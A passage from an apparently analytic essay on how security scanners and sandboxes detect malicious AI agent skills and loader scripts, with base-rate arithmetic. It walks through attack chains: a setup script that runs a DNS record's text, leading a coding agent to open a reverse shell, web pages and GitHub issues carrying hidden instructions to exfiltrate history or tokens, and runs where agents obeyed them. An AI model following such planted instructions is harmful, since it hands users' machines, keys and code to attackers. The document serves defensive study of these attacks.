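But the folder doesn't always show the author's purpose. On a build server, the folders next to Tidewatch might be leftover copies from earlier builds, and deleting them would be sensible. The author might have written the step for such a server and carelessly left it in the public instructions. The code would be the same if the author wanted to destroy strangers' work.

A penetration-testing tool attacks a computer system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. It may scan networks, try stolen passwords and run commands on other machines, all of which malware also does. Liu and colleagues ran 4,287 suspicious skills in isolation, and 762 behaved in ways that called for manual review. Reviewers confirmed only 157 of these as malicious. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools with security-related functions, such as penetration testing or managing credentials.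 Checking whether a tool attacks a target the user chooses or the user's own machine helps separate harmless tools from malicious ones, but many tools legitimately do both.

A backup script and a script that steals data both read private files and send them to another computer. One of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found was a near-exact copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations. The attacker had added three lines to a 484-line file, telling the agent to run a "backup script" that uploaded the user's files to an outside server. As with Tidewatch's log upload, the main difference from a legitimate version is who controls the server.

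Scanners also often treat harmless use of credentials as dangerous. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings that had led scanners to block harmless skills, and 36% concerned access to credentials or local data. Nearly half of those involved normal use of an online service. One skill that makes phone calls for the user was blocked for sending its key to the company that issued it.

Even experts who have seen a skill run can disagree about its purpose. Two reviewers on Liu and colleagues' team independently judged each of 157 skills malicious, and the registries removed them all. When Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157, they confirmed only 95 as malicious. They judged 34 benign and the other 28 risky or suspicious. The removals don't resolve the disagreement, because a registry has little reason to keep a skill that security researchers have reported.

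AI reviewers also often see the dangerous behaviour but misjudge it. Yang and colleagues tested skill-vetter, a set of instructions that guides a coding agent through a security review, with three different models. It missed malicious skills 177 times. In 151 of those cases, the agent found the threat but dismissed it as harmless or outside the review's scope.

### When the attacker writes the documentation

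Documentation can explain why a program needs a capability. If it describes a project as a backup tool, a reviewer has reason to expect uploads. Comparing the description with the code also catches many attacks. Liu and colleagues found that 73% of the malicious skills they studied had features that no reader could have inferred from the public description.

The other 27% had no such features, so a scanner that checked only for undocumented behaviour would have passed them. An attacker can also use documentation to reassure the reader. More than half of the 157 skills came from one publisher, who imitated 85 brands and used the same text each time. In that text, the publisher promised that credentials were "never transmitted", but the skill installed a program from an outside server.

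A direct contradiction like this is strong evidence against a skill, because an honest author would have little reason to make a false promise about credentials. A vaguer mismatch is much weaker evidence. Yang and colleagues examined false alarms about skills that seemed to exceed their stated scope. They found that 43% involved a real mismatch, such as an exaggerated description or needlessly broad permissions, but these skills were careless or oversold rather than malicious.

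A match between documentation and code is even weaker evidence of innocence. Tidewatch's documentation correctly describes the clean-up as a way to free disk space, but an attacker can describe a harmful step accurately and give a plausible reason for it. Evidence from outside the repository, such as who owns a server or whether a well-known company links to the project from its own site, is harder to fake. Even that can mislead if an attacker has taken over an honest maintainer's account.

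Someone deciding whether to run a repository may not need to know whether its author meant harm, because a careless clean-up step can delete as much as a malicious one. They mainly need to know which files a step will change and where it will send data. Intent matters more to a marketplace, which has to decide whether to ban an author.

### How often scanners flag skills, and how rarely they agree

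The marketplaces' own figures suggest that their scanners often flag skills for what they can do rather than what they are meant to do. Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and GitHub for *Context Matters*. ClawHub had flagged 46.8% of its listings, Skills.sh 23% and SkillsDirectory 6%. In a later study by Yang and colleagues, one scanner, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills.

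Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh that all five had examined. Three were the marketplace's own scanners, one was Cisco's, and the researchers built the fifth with GPT-5.3.

| Number of scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18,709 |
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| All five | 33 |

Together, the five scanners flagged 8,402 skills, but all five agreed on only 33. The other alarms could still be correct, because each scanner might specialise in different attacks. But if most of the alarms were correct, nearly a third of all the skills scanned would be malicious, and most scanners would be missing most of them.

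Manual checks of other alarms suggest false positives. *MalTool* (2026) describes a review in which two researchers read the code and descriptions of 200 AI agent tools chosen at random from those a scanner had flagged. They found no explicit malicious behaviour in any of the tools.

Flag rates are even higher for whole repositories. On Skills.sh, 19% of skills had at least one alarm, but 46% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill, because many repositories contain several skills. Among repositories with more than 1,000 stars, the share was 51%, so a rule that rejected any repository with an alarm would exclude about half of them.

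Holzbauer and colleagues rechecked 2,887 flagged cases by reading the surrounding project, and only 15 remained suspicious. This number is hard to interpret because a case counted as suspicious only if the skill matched its repository, the repository looked suspicious, and the project was not a security tool. A hostile skill slipped into an honest project would therefore not count. The researchers also scored how well each repository supported its skill, taking into account the project's age and popularity, and found weak support in 121 cases (4.2%). The sample left out ClawHub, the marketplace with the highest flag rate, because its skills had no GitHub repository to examine.

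More fundamentally, the study had no ground truth, meaning a set of cases whose correct answers were already known, so nobody knows how many of the 2,872 cleared cases were harmless. A manual check of 18 repositories found nothing malicious, but a sample that small is compatible with a true malicious rate of up to about 15%. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build a repository that looks harmless and hide the malicious behaviour elsewhere.

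Repository context therefore helps most when honest people wrote the project and the question is whether one part of it belongs there. It helps much less with a stranger's repository, where the same attacker may have written the skill, the code around it and the README.

### Why most alarms can be false even when recall is high

Malicious skills are probably rare, which makes false alarms a bigger problem than test results suggest. Take 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. The 1% share is an assumption. Cisco's Skill Scanner had a recall of 0.91 and flagged 33 of 60 harmless skills in a test by Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*. At those rates, it would produce:

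- True alarms: 100 × 0.91 = 91
- False alarms: 9,900 × 33/60 = 5,445
- Precision: 91 / (91 + 5,445) = 1.6%

About 60 of every 61 alarms would be false. In the test, the scanner's precision was 69%, because 80 of the 140 skills were malicious.

The true share of malicious skills could be well above or below 1%. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 among 98,380, or 0.16%, and consider this a lower bound. They also reviewed a tenth of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed, and 93% of those contained code that runs only under a condition their test had not met. If all such skills were malicious, which seems unlikely, the share would be about 4%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be about 0.3% if the share were 0.16%, and about 6% if it were 4%.

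The false-positive rate is also uncertain. Truong-Le and colleagues tested only 60 harmless skills and counted a skill as flagged if the scanner raised even one alert. When Holzbauer and colleagues ran the same scanner on two marketplaces, it flagged only 14% and 17% of all skills. If it flagged 15% of harmless skills and its recall stayed at 0.91, precision would be about 6%, assuming 1% of skills are harmful. That is better, but it still means about 16 false alarms for every correct alert.

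Other scanners make different trade-offs. The table applies their test results to the same 10,000 skills. The figures for skill-vetter come from Yang and colleagues, who ran it with the open model Qwen3.6. Those for Snyk and VirusTotal come from *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The tests used different skills, so small differences between scanners mean little.

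| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco, default settings | 91% | 55% | 91 | 5,445 | 1.6% |
| skill-vetter | 93% | 6.3% | 93 | 624 | 13% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 29 | 203 | 12% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 22 | 10 | 69% |

VirusTotal is the only scanner whose alarms would mostly be correct, and it would miss 78 of the 100 malicious skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which combines skills from 13 public sources, also reports that current scanners keep false alarms down largely by missing more attacks. It finds that classifiers trained on labelled skills flag too many harmless ones from sources absent from their training data.

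An alarm from the Cisco scanner would raise the probability that a given skill is malicious only from 1% to 1.6%. A pass would be more informative, lowering the probability to about 0.2%, because the scanner would pass 4,455 harmless skills and 9 malicious ones. The 0.2% figure assumes that published malicious skills resemble those in the test, and it would be too low if attackers check their skills against the scanner before publishing them.

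## Payloads that arrive only when the code runs

Tidewatch's setup script contacts a web address and runs whatever comes back, so even a perfect analysis of the repository's files can't reveal what the script will do. In June 2026, security researchers showed that an attack of this kind works against a coding agent, and they claimed that no scanner could catch it. They were right that a scanner can't identify the payload from the files, but the code that fetches and runs it is in the repository. A scanner can flag that code if its users accept some false alarms about legitimate projects that install software the same way.

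### The 0DIN demonstration

0DIN is Mozilla's bug bounty platform for generative AI. Two of its researchers, Hall and Engelbrecht, built a repository for an invented deployment tool and asked Claude Code to get it running. The attack had three parts.

1. The setup notes told the reader to install the required packages and then run an initialisation command once before using the tool.
2. The tool's Python package refused to work until someone had initialised it. Its error message named the same command.
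3. The initialisation command started a setup script, which looked up a DNS record and ran the record's text as a command. DNS is the system that translates website names into network addresses, but its records can also hold arbitrary text. The attacker controlled this one.

Claude Code read the notes, installed the packages, tried to use the tool and got the error. It then ran the documented command as a routine repair. The DNS record held an encoded command that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's server that lets the attacker run commands on that machine. The developer's terminal showed only two one-line messages, that initialisation was under way and that the environment was ready.

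The attacker then had the developer's access to the machine, including any API keys in the environment variables, and could install a back door before the connection closed. The attacker could also edit the DNS record to give the next victim a different payload without changing the repository.

In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, agents always refused a fix that appeared only in an error message. In Hall and Engelbrecht's attack, the setup notes and the error message agreed, and the fix ran the project's own code instead of installing an unknown package, so it probably looked more ordinary. They describe only one successful attack and don't report how often it worked, which model they used or what permissions Claude Code had, so their demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how likely it is to succeed.

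Neither SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* nor The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification* includes a response from Anthropic. When Anthropic declined the TrustFall finding, it said that a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's configuration. It might take the same view of a setup script.

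### Why the files cannot reveal the payload

Hall and Engelbrecht argue that because the payload never appears in the repository, "no scanner would ever catch it". They don't report testing any scanners, so the claim rests on reasoning alone. Part of that reasoning can be proved. Let F be the repository's files and r the text that the DNS record returns when the script runs.

1. The files F do not contain r.
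2. A scanner that reads only the files bases its verdict on F alone.
3. The same F can go with a harmless r, such as a command that sets the time zone, or with a hostile r, such as a command that opens a reverse shell.
4. The scanner therefore gives the same verdict in both cases, and in one of them the verdict is wrong.

| Verdict on F | If r is harmless | If r is hostile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag | False alarm | Correct |
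| Pass | Correct | Missed attack |

An LLM judge may give different answers on different runs, but this doesn't help it tell the hostile case from the harmless one. If it flags F with probability p, its recall and false-positive rate on such pairs are both p, which is no better than flagging at random.

A scanner cannot inspect a payload that arrives only when the code runs, even if the code is a three-line script that the scanner can analyse completely. A more capable model or more computing time would make no difference, because the payload is not available during the scan. Cohen's proof about viruses describes a different limit, which relies on programs that are hard to analyse.

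However, the proof supports a narrower claim than the one Hall and Engelbrecht make. It shows that a scanner can't tell the harmless case from the hostile one, but a scanner can still catch the attack by flagging both. Flagging the harmless case is a false alarm if the user wants to know whether today's DNS record will do damage, but it is correct if the user wants to know whether a stranger can decide what runs on their machine, which the files are enough to show. A scanner can also avoid both a missed attack and a false alarm by reporting that it could not determine what the script will run.

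The setup script in Hall and Engelbrecht's repository executes whatever an outsider's DNS record contains, which makes it a back door even when the record is harmless. This makes it hard to accept their description of every file in the repository as boring and free of malicious code. They also say that static analysis would find only a DNS lookup, but a careful analysis would find that the script executes the result, which is much more suspicious. Claude Code could have noticed this too if it had read the script before running the command.

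### Finding the loader

To find loaders, a scanner has to trace content from the network to a place where the program executes it. Taint analysis often works in the other direction, following private data out to the network. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill scanner that tracks data in both directions. It gives each piece of data a confidentiality label, which limits who may receive it, and an integrity label, which limits what it may control. A command on a public web page isn't confidential, but it has low integrity because the page's author can change it, so the scanner raises an alarm if a program executes it.

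The scanner also follows data between variables and functions, including across files. If a program adds its own text to a downloaded command, the result keeps the low-integrity label. This check should flag the 0DIN script if the scanner treats a DNS reply as network input, but a rule written only for web downloads might miss it.

At least one public tool, Snyk's *Skill Inspector*, checks for loaders. Its "unverifiable dependencies" category covers programs downloaded at run time and settings fetched from remote servers. According to the tool's description, a skill may appear harmless as published but link to software that later compromises the agent. The category is rated only medium severity, however. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who work at Snyk, recommend that marketplaces hold skills with critical findings for review, so a skill whose only finding was a loader would not be held.

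SkillsMetric detected only 8 of 29 skills with remote scripts (28%), though with so few samples the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 46%. Its scoring explains much of the shortfall. SkillsMetric has keyword rules for common download commands, but keywords alone cannot reach its threshold of 25 points. Chen and colleagues deliberately set the threshold above the scores of most real skills. When they scored the main text files of 138,133 published skills, 95% got less than 17 points and only 1.75% reached 25. SkillsMetric therefore treats a download as one weak sign among many, and a rule aimed at the execution of remote content would probably find more loaders.

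Agents did not reliably notice remote scripts while using the skills either. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 53% of the remote-script samples and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 10%.

A scanner also has to open the file that contains the loader. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a detector that scores a skill's Markdown text, including any initialisation step it prescribes, and sends high-scoring skills to a human reviewer. The detector does not cover behaviour that appears only in the accompanying code. In the 0DIN repository, such a detector would read an ordinary instruction to initialise the tool, but not the script that executes the DNS record.

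### Honest projects that do the same

Many legitimate tools install themselves by downloading and running a script from the developer's website, and others fetch their own updates. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent following Moltbook's skill checks every few hours for a new version and, if there is one, replaces the skill's instruction files with those from the Moltbook site. The researchers warn that Moltbook's operator could use this to hijack 1.5 million users. Nothing suggests that the operator intends to, but an attacker's skill could contain the same update instructions.

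A loader is a good reason to look more closely at a skill but not enough to conclude that it is malicious. Snyk's scan found remote code or instructions in 2.9% of 3,984 ClawHub skills (about 116) and in 21% of the 76 confirmed malicious ones (about 16). So roughly one in seven skills with a loader was confirmed malicious, compared with one in 52 overall. The true share may be higher, because the researchers did not have time to review every skill they flagged.

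The rule also flagged only 2 of the 100 most used skills on Skills.sh. Whole repositories may well trigger it more often, since downloading files is a large part of what setup scripts do.

Gandhi and colleagues found similar weaknesses in well-known projects. They scanned 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contained any. Their scanner reported 59 findings in 43 skills, and three independent analysts confirmed 53 of them. The researchers merged findings about the same operation into 41 distinct vulnerabilities, 21 of which let outside content control the code or commands that a skill ran. None of the affected skills was malicious, so the researchers class an unpinned download-and-run command as a weakness and reserve "malicious" for deliberate harm.

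To limit false alarms, their scanner has a language model check each finding against the source files. The model's instructions exempt code fetched at run time if it comes from the tool's official distribution channel. This makes sense for a well-known tool, whose official website is easy to identify, but works less well for a stranger's repository. In the 0DIN demonstration, the deployment tool and the DNS record both belonged to the same invented project, so a reviewer could easily have accepted the record as the tool's official channel. The exemption is safe only if the reviewer has evidence from outside the repository about who runs the channel and whether they deserve trust.

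How much harm a false alarm does also depends on who receives it. A marketplace that blocked every loader would turn away honest developers, while a user about to run one unfamiliar project would only spend a few minutes finding out what the script downloads.

### Downloads with a fixed hash

Some setup scripts include the hash of the file they download and stop if the file doesn't match. The proof then fails at its third step, because the same repository can no longer be paired with either a harmless or a hostile download. A scanner can fetch the file, confirm the hash and examine the contents like any other code. When the agent runs the script later, the script will either use that same file or stop.

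For this to work, the hash must be in the files that the scanner read. If the script fetches the hash from the same server as the download, the server's owner can change both. If the downloaded file fetches more code when it runs, the scanner has to check that code too. Every download in the chain needs a fixed hash, because a file without one could contain anything.

A fixed hash doesn't suit a setting that is meant to change, such as the address of the nearest server. A legitimate project's script can instead treat the reply as data, for example by accepting it only if it matches one of five region names listed in the repository. The server's owner could then choose one of those regions but could not send a command, and a scanner could confirm this from the files.

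### Scanners that fetch the content themselves

A scanner could also look up the DNS record or download the script. The fetch would have exposed the payload on the day of the 0DIN demonstration, assuming the scanner decoded it, but would have returned a harmless settings command on the day Tidewatch was published.

When the scanner fetches the reply, its verdict no longer depends on the files alone, so the proof's second premise fails. But a similar proof applies. The scanner now bases its verdict on F and s, the reply it received. The same F and s can occur with either a harmless or a hostile r, because the server's owner can change the reply after the scan or send different replies to different visitors. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same point about skills, where detection depends on what the server holds when the agent uses the skill.

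Fetching the remote content during a scan is still worthwhile, because a malicious reply is strong evidence of an attack and some attackers won't vary what they send. A harmless reply is much weaker evidence of safety, especially if days pass before the agent runs the script. A scanner could repeat the request to see whether the reply changes, or check how recently someone registered the domain. These checks could raise or lower suspicion, but they can't show what the server will send when the agent runs the script.

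Saving the reply and making the script use the saved copy is more dependable. The script then runs the same content that was scanned, as with a fixed hash. This requires editing the script or intercepting its request.

Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show users what a setup command will run, including anything its scripts fetch. This would help only if the agent runs the same copy it displayed. If the agent looks up the value to show the user and the script then looks it up again, the second reply may be different.

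### Instructions to read a web page

A loader can also be a sentence in the documentation, such as a request to read the setup guide at a certain address before starting. That page may contain instructions that the agent can carry out with its ordinary tools. The same proof applies, with the page's text in place of the DNS value.

These loaders are much harder to tell apart from harmless text, because legitimate documentation is full of links. Snyk has a separate category for skills that fetch and process third-party content. It applied to 17.7% of ClawHub skills, about six times as many as the category for remote code and instructions, but was a weaker sign of malice. Compared with ClawHub skills in general, confirmed malicious skills were about three times as likely to process third-party content and about seven times as likely to load remote code or instructions.

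The 531 websites in Unit 42's report of 5 December 2026 show what such a page can contain. According to Abbi Labs, each site served the "backup" instructions at an address where agents often look for a plain-text version of a web page, so an agent could receive them after visiting the site for an unrelated reason. The instructions tell the agent to copy the project's history to the outside server at the start of a session, after significant changes and before finishing. Antipov (2026), in *Самый вежливый вор кода*, points out that the history includes any password or key that someone committed and later deleted. It does not include changes the user hasn't committed.

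Someone registered the destination domain on 1 November, and Unit 42 observed the file on 3 December. The sites were mostly parked, newly registered or gambling domains, although 20 ranked among the million most popular websites. Unit 42 has not connected to the destination server and does not know how long the sites had served the file or whether any agent obeyed it. The report is therefore good evidence that someone tried to give agents these instructions, but not that anyone lost data. If a repository's documentation linked to one of these sites, a scan of the repository would find only the link.

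In another case, agents did act on what they read. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that documentation files on more than 100 websites referred to potentially dangerous software, which many visiting agents installed automatically. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* puts the number at 120 domains and describes the references as unclaimed, meaning that a criminal could take them over. A scanner could read the repository and the documentation page and find only an ordinary reference to software. An attacker could later claim the name and choose what the agent installed, without editing either one.

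Gandhi and colleagues measured how often two agents obeyed text from outside sources. In one test, an attacker's GitHub issue contained a hidden instruction, which stayed in the agent's saved conversation history. When a skill later retrieved that history, the instruction could make the agent send an unauthorised Slack message. In the other, an item in a news feed contained an instruction to point a diagnostic tool at an attacker's web address, and the tool then sent the user's login token there.

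| Agent | Obeyed the hidden instruction | Sent the token to the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 2 of 12 runs | 5 of 12 runs |
| GLM-5 | 7 of 12 runs | 6 of 12 runs |

Twelve runs are too few to give a precise rate, and newer models may resist the attacks better. The researchers had also approved shell commands in advance, which made the attacks easier. But the skills were unmodified copies of published ones, the scanner had reported no vulnerability in any of them individually, and all the hostile text came from outside them.

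### What *Scan Before You Install* says its scanner cannot trace

Gandhi and colleagues' scanner does well on standard tests. On a set of 556 skills, it had 96% recall and a false-positive rate of about 4%. It nevertheless has limits that a stronger language model would not remove, because it does not execute skills and the model that reviews their instructions has no web access. The researchers list several kinds of content it cannot follow:

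- Code that a program fetches from the network. The scanner can find the request but not the reply.
- Code that a program assembles while running. The scanner can read code that a Python program stores as literal text, but not code that exists only after the program has combined or calculated the pieces.
- Data in scripts written in languages other than Python, JavaScript and shell.
- Instructions that a skill manager (a program that installs and updates skills) downloads during installation and the agent loads in later sessions.

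The last of these caused the scanner's only miss in a check of its recall on real skills. Analysts reviewed 52 skills from eight repositories by hand and found nine vulnerabilities, eight of which the scanner had reported. In the ninth, a skill manager fetched content from a registry during installation, and that content became standing instructions for the agent. Nine cases are too few to estimate recall well, and the scanner had already found something in all eight repositories. Still, the miss shows that instructions arriving after the scan can be a real weakness in a project whose developers mean no harm.

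Developers could remove the third limit by adding support for more languages, because the scripts are in the repository. For fetched instructions, better software could identify the request and report that the scan is missing some of the agent's future instructions, but it couldn't read them in advance unless the skill manager kept their contents from changing.

### Code that a model writes at run time

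A program can also send a language model a request for code and then run the result. The repository contains the request, but the code does not exist until the program runs. If the attacker controls the server that answers the request, the attacker can return any code, as in the 0DIN attack. If the program uses a reputable company's model, the attacker can influence the code only through the request and anything else the program sends. A scanner can read a request for code that collects passwords as easily as it can read the code itself.

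A vague request is harder to judge. Suppose Tidewatch's clean-up step told the agent to free as much disk space as it could, instead of giving a deletion command. One agent might clear temporary files, and another might delete the user's neighbouring projects. The same agent might do either on different runs, depending on how full the disk was or how the user had worded the task. The same files could therefore lead to a harmless or a harmful result, even though no attacker controlled a server and the author may have meant well.

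An LLM judge could flag the sentence because it sets no limit on what the agent may delete. A scanner could also give the instruction to a model many times and count how often the resulting commands would do damage. That would estimate the risk for one model under the tested conditions, but the user's agent may run a different model on a machine with different files.

A general rule against executing model-written code would be useful for ordinary programs, where a reviewer can ask why the program needs to run such code. It would not work for instruction files, because a coding agent writes and runs commands for nearly every task.

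## What running a repository in a sandbox adds and what it misses

Some payloads don't exist in a repository until something runs, so the only way to see them is to run the code. A sandbox makes this safer by keeping the code away from the user's files and accounts. People use sandboxes for observation, which means recording what a project does to judge whether it is malicious, and for restriction, which means limiting what it can do regardless of that judgment. Observation fails if the payload doesn't act during the test. Restriction still applies if the payload acts later, but it prevents only the kinds of harm that the limits cover.

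### How a sandbox records behaviour

A program makes a system call, which is a request to the operating system, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a server. A sandbox can log these calls for programs in any language. The sandbox that Truong-Le and colleagues built for *The Devil Wears Markdown* logs system calls, captures network traffic, and compares the home and temporary folders before and after each run.

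With Tidewatch, such a log would show the credential-stealing dependency's install script connecting to an unfamiliar server. Many legitimate install scripts do the same, so researchers plant fake credentials in the sandbox to check whether a script sends them out. If a fake cloud key appears in a message to a server unrelated to the cloud provider, the script has almost certainly stolen it.

Searching the traffic for the fake key works only if the key leaves in readable form. The search could miss it if, for example, a skill tells the agent to compress the user's private login key before uploading it. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillDetonate, a tool published in July that avoids this problem by having an agent use a skill inside a sandbox and following the data from program to program.

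1. A program asks to read the key file. The sandbox returns a marker, such as "#data1", in place of the contents, so no real key is at risk.
2. The program writes a compressed copy. The copy no longer contains the text "#data1", but SkillDetonate marks every file that a program writes after reading marked data.
3. Another program reads the copy and connects to a server that isn't on the approved list. SkillDetonate reports a leak.

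The marker also makes it possible to trace data through the language model, which a system-call log can't do. The model receives only "#data1", so if that string later appears in one of its commands, the data must have come from the key file.

SkillDetonate has a separate rule for changes to the machine. It flags a skill that writes outside its permitted folders, or that installs, downloads or runs a program from an untrusted source.

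Marking files this way seems to prevent far more false alarms than it causes. When Ji and colleagues turned the tracing off, the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%, while detection hardly changed. Marking could still cause a false alarm if a program reads the key and then writes something unrelated.

### How well SkillDetonate did

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on 150 malicious skills from a research benchmark. It detected 97% of them, averaged over the original skills and disguised copies, and flagged 2% of harmless skills. On 622 malicious skills from a real marketplace, it detected 87% on average. Disguising the marketplace skills cut the best static scanner's detection rate from 99% to 10%, while SkillDetonate's stayed between 84% and 91%.

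That static scanner, made by Cisco, detected 99% of the undisguised real skills, compared with SkillDetonate's 88%. The skills may have been easy for a rule-based scanner because so many had the same authors. They came from *MalSkillBench*, in which two accounts had published 569 of the 703 real malicious skills. Ji and colleagues left out 81 of the 703, mainly because they couldn't reproduce the harm in a single Linux sandbox. At least 488 of the remaining 622 (78%) came from those two accounts, so the 87% mostly measures performance on their skills. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81 omitted skills, its detection rate on the originals would have been about 78%.

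The 2% false-positive rate is also uncertain. It comes from testing 50 harmless skills in three forms each, which produced 3 false alarms in 150 tests. Cisco's scanner flagged only one of the same 50 skills in their original form, but 33 of 60 harmless skills in Truong-Le and colleagues' test. Either the 50 skills were unusually easy or the two teams counted alarms differently.

If SkillDetonate had 87% recall and a 2% false-positive rate on 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, it would raise 87 true alarms and 198 false ones. About 31% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 13% for skill-vetter at similar recall. SkillDetonate took about two and a half minutes per skill and Cisco's scanner took 21 seconds, but even the longer time is a short wait for someone checking a single project.

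### What this means for fetched payloads

Ji and colleagues define skill malware as self-contained, meaning the skill's own files produce the harmful behaviour when an agent follows them faithfully. Tidewatch's remote script doesn't clearly fit this definition, because Tidewatch's files contain only a loader and the payload comes from a server. On a strict reading of the definition, the headline results don't cover such an attack.

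The test set seems to have been broader than the definition. In *MalSkillBench*, 607 of the 703 real malicious skills instruct the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Ji and colleagues omitted 81 of the 703, so at least 526 of the 622 they used (85%) had a fake prerequisite. Many of these prerequisites probably came from outside the skill. In one campaign that the researchers mention, over 300 skills contained instructions for agents to fetch and run a password-stealing program. SkillDetonate could flag such a skill as soon as the agent ran the download, whatever the program then did.

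The 87% is therefore some evidence that a sandbox can catch loaders, but not that it can determine whether the payloads they fetch are malicious. Ji and colleagues don't give separate results for skills that fetch their payloads. Some misses occurred because the agent didn't carry out a "fetch and run" step, and others because a server no longer answered. The rule against untrusted sources would also flag legitimate projects that install from a developer's website, unless someone had listed the site as trusted.

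On the day Tidewatch was published, the sandbox would record a connection and a harmless settings command. SkillDetonate might not flag this, because its rule refers to programs from untrusted sources, and here the setup script receives a line of text in reply and executes it.

### How much runtime evidence adds to reading

*The Devil Wears Markdown*, from November 2026, measures how much seeing a skill run helps a judge decide whether it is malicious. Truong-Le and colleagues gave their own system different kinds of evidence about the same 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills on which they had tested Cisco's scanner. The language model Qwen3.5 122B makes the system's final decision.

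They compared the results using F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. With all the evidence, the system caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and raised 5 false alarms. Recall was 68/80 = 0.85 and precision was 68/73 = 0.93, so F1 was (2 × 0.93 × 0.85) / (0.93 + 0.85) = 0.89.

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) | F1 |
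| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The skill's files | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Files and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Files and runtime evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Files, runtime evidence and static findings | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Cisco's scanner, for comparison | 73 | 33 | 0.79 |

Runtime evidence made the largest difference. Adding static findings to it caught five more malicious skills and missed none that runtime evidence alone had caught. If static findings had no effect, a result that one-sided would still occur about 6% of the time, so the improvement from 0.85 to 0.89 is only suggestive. The researchers ran each skill in the sandbox only once, and another run might have produced different evidence.

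The runtime evidence came from an agent using Claude Opus 4.8, which tried out each skill for up to five minutes. It was told to skip anything unsafe, not to run unknown remote code, and to record what it skipped and why. The system then converted the record into a score out of 100, with 35 as the threshold for malicious. A skill could count as malicious without having done anything harmful, because a dangerous instruction that the agent refused scored at least 85 if the system could trace it to the skill's files.

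Scoring refusals this way is reasonable, but it complicates the comparison. Opus 4.8 may be better than the Qwen model at spotting dangerous instructions, in which case some of the rise from 0.70 to 0.85 came from having a second, stronger model read the skills rather than from running them. To check this, the researchers would need to have Opus 4.8 read the skills without running them, which they didn't do.

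This sandbox can show that a skill requested a payload, but not what the payload would have done. That makes it hard to clear legitimate skills that download and run code. One of the five false alarms was a research skill whose documented installation downloaded and ran a vendor's script. Its runtime score was 27.5, below the threshold, but the system ultimately classified it as malicious, with a score of 92.

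### Choosing what to run

*"Do Not Mention This to the User"*, by Liu and colleagues (February 2026), confirmed 157 malicious skills, all from candidates that a static scan had chosen. The researchers used text rules and a language model to search 98,380 skills for 14 patterns, and ran only the 4,287 that matched at least one. Each ran in a container with fake keys and a 60-second limit, and the researchers tried several different requests. They reviewed a skill by hand if, for example, it sent out a fake key or contacted an undocumented server.

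Running the candidates removed many of the static scan's false alarms. It couldn't reveal an attack that matched none of the 14 patterns, because Liu and colleagues didn't run the other 94,093 skills. They did check for missed attacks, but only in a sample of skills the static scan had flagged.

The researchers also ran a small number of unflagged skills because they needed 150 harmless examples for a separate test. Two reviewers read each skill's code and watched it run, and the team replaced 12 skills on which the reviewers disagreed. Even if all 12 were harmless, finding nothing malicious among 162 skills is compatible with a true malicious rate of up to about 1.8%, or roughly 1,700 of the 94,093. The real number may be far lower, but these results don't rule out that the study missed many more malicious skills than it found.

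*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes an even more selective sandbox test, limited to skills that both the researchers' own scanner and a marketplace scanner have flagged. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) instead runs skills without preselecting them. It cites earlier projects of comparable size, in which researchers ran 30,801 voice-assistant skills and 48,332 browser extensions.

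Human review would probably limit sandboxing at scale more than computing time would, since 18% of the skills Liu and colleagues ran needed it. At 60 seconds per skill, a server like theirs could run all 98,380 in a little over a day if it handled 64 at once. Someone checking one repository doesn't face this problem of scale and can run it in a sandbox whether or not a static scan flagged it.

### Why a quiet run may mean little

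When SkillDetonate missed a real attack, it was most often because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it. A cautious agent is therefore a poor choice for testing, because the user's own agent may follow instructions that the test agent ignores. Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent for the sandbox that carries out every instruction.

Other attacks depend on a condition that the test may not meet. Tidewatch's log upload happens only after a failed run, so a sandbox run in which everything worked would not record it. The destructive clean-up would run, but with no other projects in the sandbox it would have nothing to delete. A tester would have to place decoy folders next to Tidewatch to see the damage.

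It therefore matters how a tool reports a run in which nothing happened. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a system that returns "inconclusive" if the agent refused, time ran out or the suspicious code never ran. Many AgentTrap runs would get this label because the agent never reached the attack.

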